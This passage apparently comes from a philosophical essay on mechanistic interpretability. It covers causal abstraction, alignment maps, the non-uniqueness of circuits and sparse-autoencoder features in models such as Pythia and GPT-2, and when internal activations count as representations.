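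The labels on the rock have two defects. They describe only what happened, not what the rock would have done if it had started in state B. They also treat each state as a single thing, whereas a real program's state usually consists of several variables. In 1996 David Chalmers proposed stricter conditions. The physical system must have a separate part for each component of the computation's state, and these parts must affect one another as the components do.

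Geiger, Harding and Icard keep Chalmers's idea and use the theory of causal models to explain what "in the same way" means. They assume that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation. Some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, deny this.

### Matching interventions

Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs agree, meaning that both contain identical objects or both contain different ones. Two squares agree with two smiling faces, and a square with a circle agrees with a smiling face with a frowning one. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons have not shown that they can. An obvious algorithm takes four inputs, A₁ to A₄, and makes three comparisons:

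B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise;

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise;

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise.

These rules form a causal model, a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of others. An intervention replaces one of the rules with a constant. If we set B₂ to 1, for example, C depends only on the first pair.

A neural network is a causal model too, with one variable for each neuron. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

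τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the low-level model, here the network, and H is the high-level model, here the algorithm. An intervention on the network is written i, and L_i is the network after that intervention. ω (omega) turns i into the matching intervention on the algorithm. "Run" gives the values of all the variables once a model has finished computing, and τ (tau) translates the network's values into the algorithm's. Read aloud, the equation is "tau of the run of L under i equals the run of H under omega of i". We must get the same result whether we intervene on the network, run it and translate its values, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm under it. The equation has to hold for every intervention ω covers, including those nobody has tried.

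In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, which alone determines the variable's value. The groups do not overlap, and some neurons may belong to none. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues show that every translation of this kind combines three operations: ignoring some neurons, bundling the others into groups, and treating several values of a group as equivalent. We also treat values as equivalent in ordinary explanations. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too.

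### A network that compares two comparisons

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network with hand-picked weights that carries out the algorithm. It uses ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero. From the inputs x₁ to x₄, the first hidden layer computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

If x₁ and x₂ are equal, the first two neurons are both zero. Otherwise, one of them holds the size of the difference and the other is zero. This pair therefore corresponds to B₁, where equal values mean "same" and unequal values mean "different". The other two neurons correspond to B₂ in the same way.

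Let a = |x₁ − x₂| and b = |x₃ − x₄|. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. These neurons correspond to nothing in the algorithm. The output is

y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)),

where zero means "agree" and a positive number means "disagree". If both pairs are the same, a, b and y are all zero. If only one pair differs, y is a hundredth of the difference. If both differ by similar amounts, the subtracted term is the larger one, and ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

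Take the input (3, 3, 5, 2), for which a = 0 and b = 3. The output is 3 − 2.97 = 0.03, so the network correctly answers "disagree". A patching test also needs a second input, such as (4, 1, 6, 6), for which a = 3 and the first two hidden neurons are 3 and 0. If we copy these two values into the run on the first input, the sum inside ReLU becomes 0 − 5.94, and the network answers "agree". The algorithm predicts this answer, because the patch changes B₁ from "same" to "different" and B₂ is already "different", so the pairs now agree. The patch did not just carry over the answer from the second run, since the network answers "disagree" to both inputs without it.

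Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often such predictions come true:

accuracy = tests in which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts ÷ all tests.

If a researcher patches in values from the same input, nothing changes, and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task. When a task has two equally common answers, guessing scores 50 per cent. Geiger and colleagues built a larger network by hand for a version of the same task with three possible shapes. This version has 81 possible inputs, so there are 531,441 ways to choose one input to run and two to supply the values of B₁ and B₂. They wrote a program to confirm that the network and the algorithm match in every case.

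The algorithm with variables A₁ to C takes only zeros and ones as inputs, and the small network matches it exactly on those. The match can fail on arbitrary numbers. If both pairs differ but one difference is more than 199 times the other, y is positive. For example, with a = 700 and b = 3, y is 697 − 695.97 = 1.03, so the network outputs "disagree" although both pairs differ.

We could say that the network carries out the algorithm but sometimes makes a mistake, or that it flawlessly carries out a different algorithm, one with an exception for lopsided differences. The algorithm with the exception fits the strict definition better. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the simpler algorithm may still explain more, for instance if the larger system treats the odd answers as errors and tends to correct them. This choice also affects whether the hidden neurons represent anything, since many philosophers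 hold that a state can represent something only if it can misrepresent it.

### Variables spread across neurons

Networks that learn by gradient descent are rarely organized this neatly. When researchers trained a network on the pairs task, they found no separate groups of neurons for B₁ and B₂, but they did find the algorithm after rotating the coordinates they used to describe a hidden layer.

*Causal Abstraction* has a simple example of such a rotation. Two neurons store two binary values, x₁ and x₂, on axes tilted by 20 degrees:

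y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂,

y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

Apart from rounding, x₁ equals 0.94y₁ − 0.34y₂, so neither neuron holds it alone. To change x₁ from 0 to 1 without changing x₂, an experimenter has to raise the first neuron by 0.94 and lower the second by 0.34.

An alignment map generalises this. It is a reversible function φ (phi) that rewrites a layer's activations as an equally long list of new variables. The experimenter applies φ, replaces some of the new variables with their values from another input, reverses φ, and lets the network continue. Researchers can learn φ with distributed alignment search, the method behind the disputed patches in GPT-2 Small. It trains φ to make the network give the answers that the algorithm predicts after these replacements.

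Geiger, Harding and Icard accordingly say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the network. Their definition does not specify which translations to permit, and an odd circuit of theirs shows how much this choice affects whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm.

The circuit computes the final answer, D₂, directly from all four inputs. It also computes whether the first pair matches, D₁, but doesn't use the result. Most people would deny that this circuit works by comparing two comparisons. But suppose we rename D₁ as B₁ and define B₂ as 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal. Then B₁, B₂ and the output are related exactly as in the algorithm. Interventions become strange, though, because to set B₁ to "different", an experimenter has to change D₁ and also rewrite the rule for D₂ so that it indicates whether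 the second pair differs.

### Any network, any algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if φ can be any reversible function, essentially every network matches every algorithm for its task. The proof assumes that

1. one could list all the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended, as one could with texts or digital images;
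2. different inputs produce different activations at every layer;
3. at every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it;
4. the network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, and still have one to spare in every layer;
5. the network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random weights meet the second condition with probability one, if we ignore numerical rounding. The fifth condition restricts the result to algorithms that give the same answers as the network, but they can reach those answers in completely different ways.

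The proof uses the fact that a real number has infinitely many digits, so a single number can identify any item on an endless list. One can therefore choose φ so that each new variable alone identifies all the activations at that layer and hence the input. Each new variable then also determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.

Patching one of these variables produces a mixed list, in which one entry identifies one input and the remaining entries identify another. No ordinary run produces such a list, so the person constructing φ can choose which activations the list maps back to. They work out what the algorithm would output after the patch and choose activations from which the network produces the same output. They can't run out of suitable activations, because the tests use at most countably many, while uncountably many lead to any given output.

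In the pairs example, φ would turn the mixture of (3, 3, 5, 2) and (4, 1, 6, 6) into activations that lead to "agree". It would do this whether or not the network compares pairs, because whoever constructed φ built the answer into it. Matching the network to a different algorithm only requires a different φ.

This triviality argument is stronger than the one about the rock. We chose the rock's labels to fit a single history, so Chalmers could object that they imply nothing about what would have happened otherwise. But φ also fits every patching test, so requiring interventions to match does not exclude it. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this result and think it plausibly affects earlier causal accounts too. Forbidding translation altogether would avoid the result, but then the two tilted neurons would not count as storing x₁ and x₂.

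### Perfect scores on untrained models

A map can exist even if nobody can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps from data. They compared the identity map, which leaves the neurons as they are; linear maps, which rotate or reflect the coordinates; and non-linear maps, which they built from reversible neural networks. They could make a non-linear map more powerful by adding layers.

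The first test used a small three-layer network that solved the pairs task more than 99 per cent of the time. With linear maps, the match with the algorithm became much worse in the third layer, as it had in earlier research. With a ten-layer non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The poor match under linear maps therefore does not establish that the two comparisons are hard to manipulate by the third layer, since the apparent location of the variables depended partly on the map.

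One algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes everything else in a single step, did not fit. Its accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible networks were too small in this case, since the activations do seem to contain the first object. The maps in the theorem were strikingly difficult to find only for this algorithm, but Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the experiments as evidence that such maps are strikingly difficult to find, even with multi-layer reversible networks.

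They then repeated the experiment on networks with random weights, and the most powerful map still reached over 80 per cent. The theorem does not cover this result, because an untrained network does not solve the task.

They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, at four sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was the choice between two names that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 Small. The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then outputs the other name. Only the two larger models learn this task. Yet with non-linear maps, the match was 100 per cent for untrained models of every size. After training, it was lower for the two smaller models, perhaps because their activations had become concentrated in a few directions, which would make information harder for the map to extract.

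The largest model began to solve the task around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage, including before any training. A four-layer map did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000, when the model may have been predicting common words and mostly ignoring the context. Maps with one or two layers gave a perfect match only later in training. Linear maps came close only at the end, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

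Researchers can rule out a perfect match with an untrained model by first checking that the model does the task, because an untrained model does not show the behaviour that the algorithm is supposed to explain. But if an eight-layer map scores 100 per cent on random weights, the same score on a trained model that does the task is still not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

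One response is to permit only linear maps. The theorem's construction sends each mixed list to hand-picked activations, which a rotation cannot do. There is also a reason to expect linear encoding: a layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can easily use any variable that a weighted sum recovers. Many studies of language models assume linear encoding, including work on arithmetic, sentiment and factual recall.

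However, some networks encode variables in other ways. In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. They found that the direction of the activations stored each symbol's identity, while their order of magnitude stored its position. In a simplified version with a sequence of two symbols, the first symbol adds 10 along its direction and the second adds 1.

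| Sequence | Strength of the A direction | Strength of the B direction |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 11 | 0 |
| AB | 10 | 1 |
| BA | 1 | 10 |
| BB | 0 | 11 |

The two strengths always add up to 11, so all four sequences lie on one straight line. No rotation can give the first and second symbols separate axes, and a researcher using only linear maps could not patch the second symbol alone. A simple non-linear rule recovers the second symbol, which is A exactly when the last digit of the A strength is 1.

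Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable has a non-linear encoding like this. The closest examples are features that need more than one dimension, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. A linear map can still pick out the plane that contains the circle, so these features are less of a problem.

The restriction to linear maps is therefore reasonable for language models, but it rests on an assumption about how they store information, and a study that uses only linear maps cannot show that the assumption is true. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps were sometimes more accurate on the task than the model itself, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. And even if a linear map matches a network to one algorithm, other algorithms may match the network equally well.

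### Charging for complexity

One could penalise complicated maps rather than forbid them. Researchers had a similar debate about probes. A powerful probe can learn to compute a property that the network itself never computes, if the activations contain the input. Some researchers proposed correcting for how much a probe can memorise. Others proposed reporting its accuracy and complexity together, or measuring how many bits it takes to describe the probe and its errors.

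Sutter and colleagues say this debate was never settled and see no principled way to settle it for alignment maps. Suppose a linear map matches a network to an algorithm in 95 per cent of tests and a two-layer map does so in all of them. Nothing about the network determines whether the 5-percentage-point improvement justifies the extra complexity.

Their own results suggest that comparing each map's score on a trained model with its score on an untrained one would partly solve the problem. For the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map does about as well before training as after it, whereas a linear map does much better after training. This shows that training made the variable easier to find, and we can conclude this without deciding how much extra accuracy would justify adding a layer to the map. The comparison is less useful when a trained network really does encode the variable in a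 complicated way, because a map powerful enough to find that encoding may already score well on random weights.

### Testing the map on new inputs

If φ is only a lookup table, it should fail on inputs outside its training data. Sutter and colleagues tested all their maps on fresh examples, and the high scores come from those tests. But when they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned something about particular names and not just about the order of giver and receiver, and testing it on fresh examples of the same kind had not revealed this.

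This requirement does not refute the theorem, because the map constructed in the proof gives the right result on every input and so cannot fail on new ones. But constructing that map would require knowing the network's activations and the algorithm's answer for every possible input, which would leave nothing to predict. In practice, researchers only have maps learned from a limited sample, and testing on new inputs can show when these fail.

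A failure on new inputs can also have more than one cause. The map may have memorised its examples, or the network may use the algorithm only for familiar names. In the second case, the map was right about those names, but the researchers' claim was too broad.

### Asking what the algorithm predicts

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept the theorem's consequence that, in a minimal sense, networks implement all these algorithms, and that even the odd circuit compares two comparisons. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. They argue that, on Woodward's account, a translation that satisfies the central equation is faultless, because we can use it to work out what would happen under each intervention and to control the outcome. They find it hard to see what else we could ask for if we only wanted to explain one fixed behaviour of one fixed network.

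This concedes too much. The map from the proof, φ, lets an experimenter make the network give whatever answer the algorithm would give, but only because somebody has already worked out that answer and built it into φ. The experimenter can control the output this way, but the algorithm plays no part in how the network normally produces it.

Another option is to accept only translations whose variables represent something, in the spirit of Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". This helps only if we can tell what a state represents without first knowing which algorithm the network carries out. If a state represents "same" just because it plays the role of B₁, then every algorithm the theorem allows has its own set of representations, and the restriction excludes none of them.

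The more promising part of their view concerns prediction. Researchers almost always want to know what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs or after further training. Suppose a child passes the pairs test with shapes and faces, and can tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down. If she uses the general algorithm, she should also pass when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, she was at best judging sameness within a limited domain.

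A 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, which Geiger, Harding and Icard cite, applied this idea to language models. They located an algorithm's variables with linear maps and used those variables to predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task. One task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered version gives the price in Turkish lira. Roughly, the models succeeded when they fitted the new input into the existing algorithm's pattern. The method helped with variants where other prediction methods could fail.

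Prediction is a better test than a high score on patching experiments, because the theorem guarantees nothing about a network whose weights have changed. But prediction is not enough by itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a predictive algorithm has to use vehicles "native to how the system works", and they do not define "native". If the only evidence that a vehicle is native is that the predictions come true, calling it native explains nothing. A probe might also predict a model's mistakes from a correlation alone, so researchers need patching experiments as well.

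Researchers could test the Dallas circuit this way. Suppose they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku further on a few sentences that don't mention Dallas, and it learned that the capital of Texas had moved to Houston. If the model finds the state and then its capital, it should now complete the Dallas sentence with "Houston", and do the same for sentences about El Paso or San Antonio. If it had stored a separate answer for each city, it would still output "Austin". Since Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut alongside the two steps, the training might also make "Houston" more likely but leave "Austin" in first place.

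## Whether a behaviour has one correct explanation

Suppose we know that y = (a + b)x and can measure x and y as often as we like. We can work out a + b from the measurements, but never a or b separately, because raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves y unchanged. Statisticians say that the sum is identifiable and that a and b are not. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense, meaning that only one explanation of a given behaviour passes the field's own tests.

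Different explanations of the same behaviour are often compatible. "The model finds the state and then its capital" and a list of the components that do this can both be true of the Dallas sentence, because they describe one process at different levels of detail. An account of how training produced the circuit can also be true, since it answers a different question. Méloux and colleagues therefore count two explanations as incompatible only if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

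### Every explanation of a tiny network

An explanation of this kind describes an algorithm and where in the network it runs. Researchers can look for these in either order. In what Méloux and colleagues call the "where-then-what" strategy, researchers first find a circuit and then interpret its parts, roughly as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 Small. In "what-then-where", they start with an algorithm, such as comparing the results of two comparisons, and use interchange interventions to find where the network runs it.

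Méloux and colleagues tried both strategies on a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit.

They deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and ran each remaining circuit as its own network. Of these circuits, 85 still computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, working from the inputs to the output and keeping only interpretations that fitted the activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

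An even smaller network, invented here for illustration, shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. From the inputs x₁ and x₂, it computes

h₁ = 4x₁ + 2x₂,

h₂ = ReLU(5x₁ + 6x₂ − 5),

y = h₁ − h₂,

and we read a positive y as 1 and anything else as 0.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1, 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

We interpret a neuron as a gate by choosing a cut-off and counting any value above it as 1. With a cut-off of 1 for h₁ and 3 for h₂, the first neuron computes "x₁ or x₂", the second computes "x₁ and x₂", and the output is 1 when "or" holds and "and" does not. With a cut-off of 3 for h₁ and 0.5 for h₂, the first neuron copies x₁, the second copies x₂, and the last step computes whether exactly one of them is 1. Both interpretations fit all four rows of the table.

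Patching is a stricter test, and only one of the two interpretations passes it. If we copy h₁ = 2 from the run on (0, 1) into the run on (0, 0), y becomes 2 and the network answers 1, as we should expect if h₁ means "or". If h₁ were a copy of x₁, the patch should change nothing, because x₁ is 0 on both inputs. The or/and interpretation predicts the right answer for all 16 ways of combining an h₁ from one run with an h₂ from another.

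However, more than one explanation in the experiment passed stricter tests. In the what-then-where strategy, Méloux and colleagues required perfect interchange intervention accuracy. They listed 56 formulas for XOR that use "and", "or" and "not" in at most three layers, and tested two algorithms by hand on the same network. They found 159 ways of matching these algorithms to the network's neurons, and both algorithms had perfect matches.

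They then trained many networks on various logic gates and changed the number of neurons in each hidden layer.

| | Where-then-what | What-then-where |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of explanations, 2 neurons per layer | 38 | 8 |
| Median number of explanations, 5 neurons per layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |
| Networks with exactly one explanation | None | Fewer than 2% |

The medians leave out networks for which Méloux and colleagues found no explanation. The counts for where-then-what are lower bounds, because the team had to skip circuits that kept most of the network.

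Training networks to compute several gates at once had the opposite effect, reducing the number of explanations. The researchers had expected this, since a network with more tasks should have less spare capacity for each. The decrease was no longer statistically significant after four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks and perform far more tasks. Their size should increase the number of explanations and their number of tasks should reduce it, so we can't infer from these trends how many explanations to expect in GPT-2.

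The large numbers may also overstate how many competing explanations there are. If a network has two working routes to the answer, each route passes when researchers run it alone, even though the correct account would mention both. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion could expose an account that left one out. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a connection that hardly matters. Choosing the simplest circuit would remove such duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can settle the matter, because it would mean rejecting an entirely different explanation for having one extra neuron. They think it more promising to require a causal reason for every component that an explanation leaves out.

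### The same problem in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a large network. Méloux and colleagues did study a network larger than the XOR one, which tells handwritten zeros from ones. They enumerated the circuits in its last few layers and found 3,209 that worked. If the earlier layers contain even one working circuit, the whole network has at least that many. But the part they enumerated was about as small as the XOR network, so the experiment provides little evidence about large layers.

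In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the right answer is "D". The researchers built sequences from tokens at each of four levels of frequency in the training text, and from a mixture. For each model in each of these five conditions, they ran an automatic search three times. The search repeatedly removes the connections that matter least to the output, and it produced 75 circuits in total.

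The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and the activations were interchangeable. This suggests that the models do not copy rare words by a separate mechanism, although the diagrams alone could give that impression. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most conditions shared were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, the two rules relied on different components, and the tests detected this.

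These results are less troubling than the XOR ones. The circuits differ in which connections they include, but they all seem to carry out the same computation. Makou and colleagues tested connections between whole components, so they can't rule out differences in the features inside a component or in how the models process particular positions in the text.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports that defensible changes to an analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studied question answering in three families of language models. It took groups of neurons that an ordinary study would report and tested every subset of each group. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The uniqueness of circuits may therefore vary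 between inputs, even within a single model.

### Features that depend on the autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders raise the question again at the level of parts. When researchers give an autoencoder a larger dictionary, meaning more directions to work with, a broad feature often gives way to several narrow ones. This is feature splitting. A simple calculation shows why it can happen. An autoencoder typically learns by minimising

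squared error + λ × (sum of the strengths),

where λ sets how heavily active features count against it. Suppose a layer's activations are (1, 0.2) in texts about Texas and (1, −0.2) in texts about California.

- With room for one direction, the best choice is (1, 0), a general "US state" feature. It has strength 1 and leaves an error of 0.04.
- With room for two, the autoencoder can point one direction at each state. The strength is then about 1.02 and the error is zero.
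- With room for three, it could keep "US state" and add a direction for each state's difference from the average. The error is again zero, but the strengths add up to 1.2, so training prefers the two narrow features.

The narrow features track a real difference in the activations. But finding them doesn't show that the network lacks a general "US state" feature, since the autoencoder dropped that feature because doing so reduced strength by 0.18. A broad feature in a small dictionary also doesn't show that the network represents all the states the same way.

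Even at a fixed size, the dictionary may not be unique. Joshi and colleagues point out that if accurate reconstruction were the only goal, any reversible mixing of the features would score just as well. A feature for speech and a feature for music could become two blends of speech and music. Asking for sparsity narrows the choice, but several sparse dictionaries can still have similar scores. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same activations can end with different dictionaries. A feature that appears in every run has better support than one that appears once, although a bias in the method could also cause the repetition.

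Another worry is that an autoencoder might find plausible features that training did not produce. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. To score a feature, they had a language model describe it from texts that activate it. The language model then used the description to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the feature.

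In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where the network received new random numbers for each occurrence of a word. Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the text itself. Any given word is rare, and a random network may largely preserve the differences between words, so an autoencoder can find a direction for "serendipitous" even if the network has learned nothing.

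Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. A good description score therefore shows that something identifiable activates a feature, but not that the network learned the feature.

Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed either its directions or its pattern of active features at random values and compared the resulting autoencoders with fully trained ones.

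| Test | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading off properties from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing behaviour by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They also made artificial data from features they had chosen themselves, so there was a correct answer to find. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. A true set of features existed in this case, but the usual score could not distinguish it from others.

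### One explanation inside the network

Many explanations can pass a test even when only one is true. In the small XOR network, the copying interpretation fitted every ordinary run but wrongly predicted what would happen under a patch. This is the best argument for thinking that a network has one correct explanation even when researchers can't yet identify it. Something definite happens at every layer, regardless of who is looking or why.

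Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a view of this kind. They call the idealised explanation of a network's behaviour, in terms of the structures it has learned, its "ur-explanation". Researchers' accounts are attempts to match it. Behavioural faithfulness only requires an account to give the same outputs as the network. Explanatory faithfulness also concerns the steps in between. If xᵢ is the network's activation at layer i and sᵢ is what the account gives for that layer, the account is explanatorily faithful to the extent that

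sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i,

for the inputs in question. Their example of an account that does well is one of how a small network learned modular arithmetic, the kind used for clock times. An account that reached the right sums by other steps would fail, however accurate its answers.

They say that the ur-explanation is unique, and base this on the same miracle argument they use to defend the reality of features. But that argument supports at most the claim that there is some real structure to find. It does not rule out two equally good accounts of that structure. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations. The two appear to be about different basic quantities, yet they make identical predictions.

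The definition of faithfulness does not guarantee a single correct explanation either. In the small XOR network, h₁ takes the values 0, 2, 4 and 6, whereas "or" takes only 0 and 1, so we have to translate one into the other before we can compare them. An explanation that gave the exact numbers would need no translation, but it would repeat the whole computation. If we allow any translation, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that almost any algorithm matches the network.

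Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts and purposes of the person who wants it. This is consistent with their view if we take the ur-explanation to be the structure that all good explanations describe. In that case the structure is unique, but researchers may still have several good explanations of it.

### Different decompositions for different aims

Williams and colleagues argue against a single true division into parts on the grounds that mechanisms contain other mechanisms. An account of a reflex treats the firing of a nerve cell as a single activity of one part, but the cell fires through another mechanism, in which channels open and close to let charged particles through. A biologist who wants to know why the leg moves will usually need the account of the reflex, while one designing an anaesthetic may need the account of the channels.

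They connect this with explanatory pluralism, the view that scientific understanding often takes several models, each suited to a different aim. The models need not fit inside one another. One way of dividing a network into parts might be best for controlling its outputs, and another for predicting how it will handle new cases.

This is a good answer to feature splitting. A "US state" feature and a "Texas" feature are compatible, just as a description of an organ is compatible with a description of its cells. It is a weaker answer to the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues held the aim and the kind of simplification fixed so that differences of purpose could not explain the disagreement. Appealing to levels does not reconcile an account in which a neuron computes "or" with one in which the same neuron copies an input.

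A pluralist doesn't have to accept both accounts, however. The copying account makes a false prediction about an intervention, so it fails by Williams and colleagues' own standard. Their view differs from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's when two accounts at the same level make the same predictions about every possible intervention. A pluralist can keep both and use whichever is more convenient. Someone who believes in a unique explanation has to hold that at most one is right, and it is hard to see what evidence could show which.

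### What all the candidates share

Joshi and colleagues propose a way to make claims without settling this dispute. They define an equivalence class as a set of hypotheses that can't be distinguished using the available evidence. For y = (a + b)x, the class contains every pair of values for a and b with the right sum. A researcher can report the sum, since all the pairs share it, but not the value of a. Likewise, a researcher should say which class of explanations the evidence supports and claim only what is true of every explanation in it.

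The class depends on what researchers can do to the network. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The two look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. In the small XOR network, patching likewise reduced two candidates to one. More varied data can also help. If mood and topic always change together in the researcher's examples, no method can separate a feature for mood from a feature for topic. Examples in which only one of them changes might make it possible to separate them.

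In line with this approach, Makou and colleagues recommend running the circuit search several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. In their study, these shared connections accounted for nearly all the performance. What the candidates share may not always be so informative, however. The 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network may have little in common beyond the fact that the network computes XOR. The approach also depends on knowing which candidates belong to the class, and in a large model researchers have only the ones they happened to find.

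### When uniqueness matters

Researchers can draw a practical conclusion without settling on a single explanation if the remaining candidates agree on that conclusion. Suppose they suppress a group of features and a model stops being rude. They can use this to control the model on similar inputs even if suppressing other groups would have worked as well. They can also refute a proposed circuit without having a better one. Méloux and colleagues think this partly explains the dispute between Makelov's group and Wu's. An account that is wrong about how a network normally produces its output may still be good enough for somebody who only wants to predict and control that output.

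How precisely features must be identified also depends on the task. According to Joshi and colleagues, steering a model requires finding the right group of directions, but not settling how to divide that group into individual features. Editing one piece of knowledge, however, requires the individual features, because if a direction blends the capital of Texas with the capital of California, a change meant for one will also affect the other.

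Removing an ability is harder still, because if engineers delete a circuit that lets a model write malicious code, the model may still be able to write it by another route. The engineers need to know about all of these circuits, but they don't have to decide which is the real one. Similarly, two accounts that agree on every test so far may make different predictions about an unfamiliar input. Before claiming that two models work differently because their circuits differ, researchers have to show that repeated searches of one model don't produce circuits that differ just as much.

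The consequences are greatest when somebody is accountable for an explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* is about circuit evidence filed as a formal record, not just published. For example, a bank might use a model to refuse a loan and submit a circuit to show that the applicant's postcode played no part. If another defensible analysis yields a circuit that includes the postcode, the bank's circuit can fail to support its claim even if it passes all the usual tests.

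## When an internal state counts as a representation, a belief or an intention

A bank that wants to show that its model ignored an applicant's postcode has to know which activations represent postcodes. Anyone who labels part of a circuit diagram "postcode" or "Texas" is claiming that a pattern of activations represents that thing. Researchers also make bolder claims, such as that a model believes one thing and says another. Believing something takes more than representing it, and intending something is different from both, so evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

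### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a road sign that reads "Paris", the paint is the vehicle and the city is the content. In a network, the vehicle might be one neuron's activation or a direction that involves thousands of neurons. Williams and colleagues point out that "feature" can mean either the vehicle (the direction) or the content (the property the direction tracks).

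In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million directions on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One direction, the well-known "Golden Gate Bridge feature", was active mainly on texts and pictures of the bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model kept returning to the bridge in its responses. The word "feature" can mean the direction, as in "the researchers amplified the feature", or the bridge itself, as in "the feature appears in a photograph". Switching between these senses makes it easy to forget that showing the direction exists is separate from showing what it represents. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that other bridges can also activate this direction, so its content may be broader than its label.

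The same autoencoder had a "sycophancy" direction, which is active when the model flatters the user. Chalmers observes that something can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. The label may therefore describe the model's behavior at that moment, and the direction need not represent sycophancy.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. She uses "pattern" to mean the activations at one place in the network across all the inputs of a task.

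- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for some input.

A successful probe shows that the information criterion holds. Let Z be the property and h the activations. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

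where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the activations and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected error, on the usual measure, is never smaller than H(Z | h), so

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − the probe's error.

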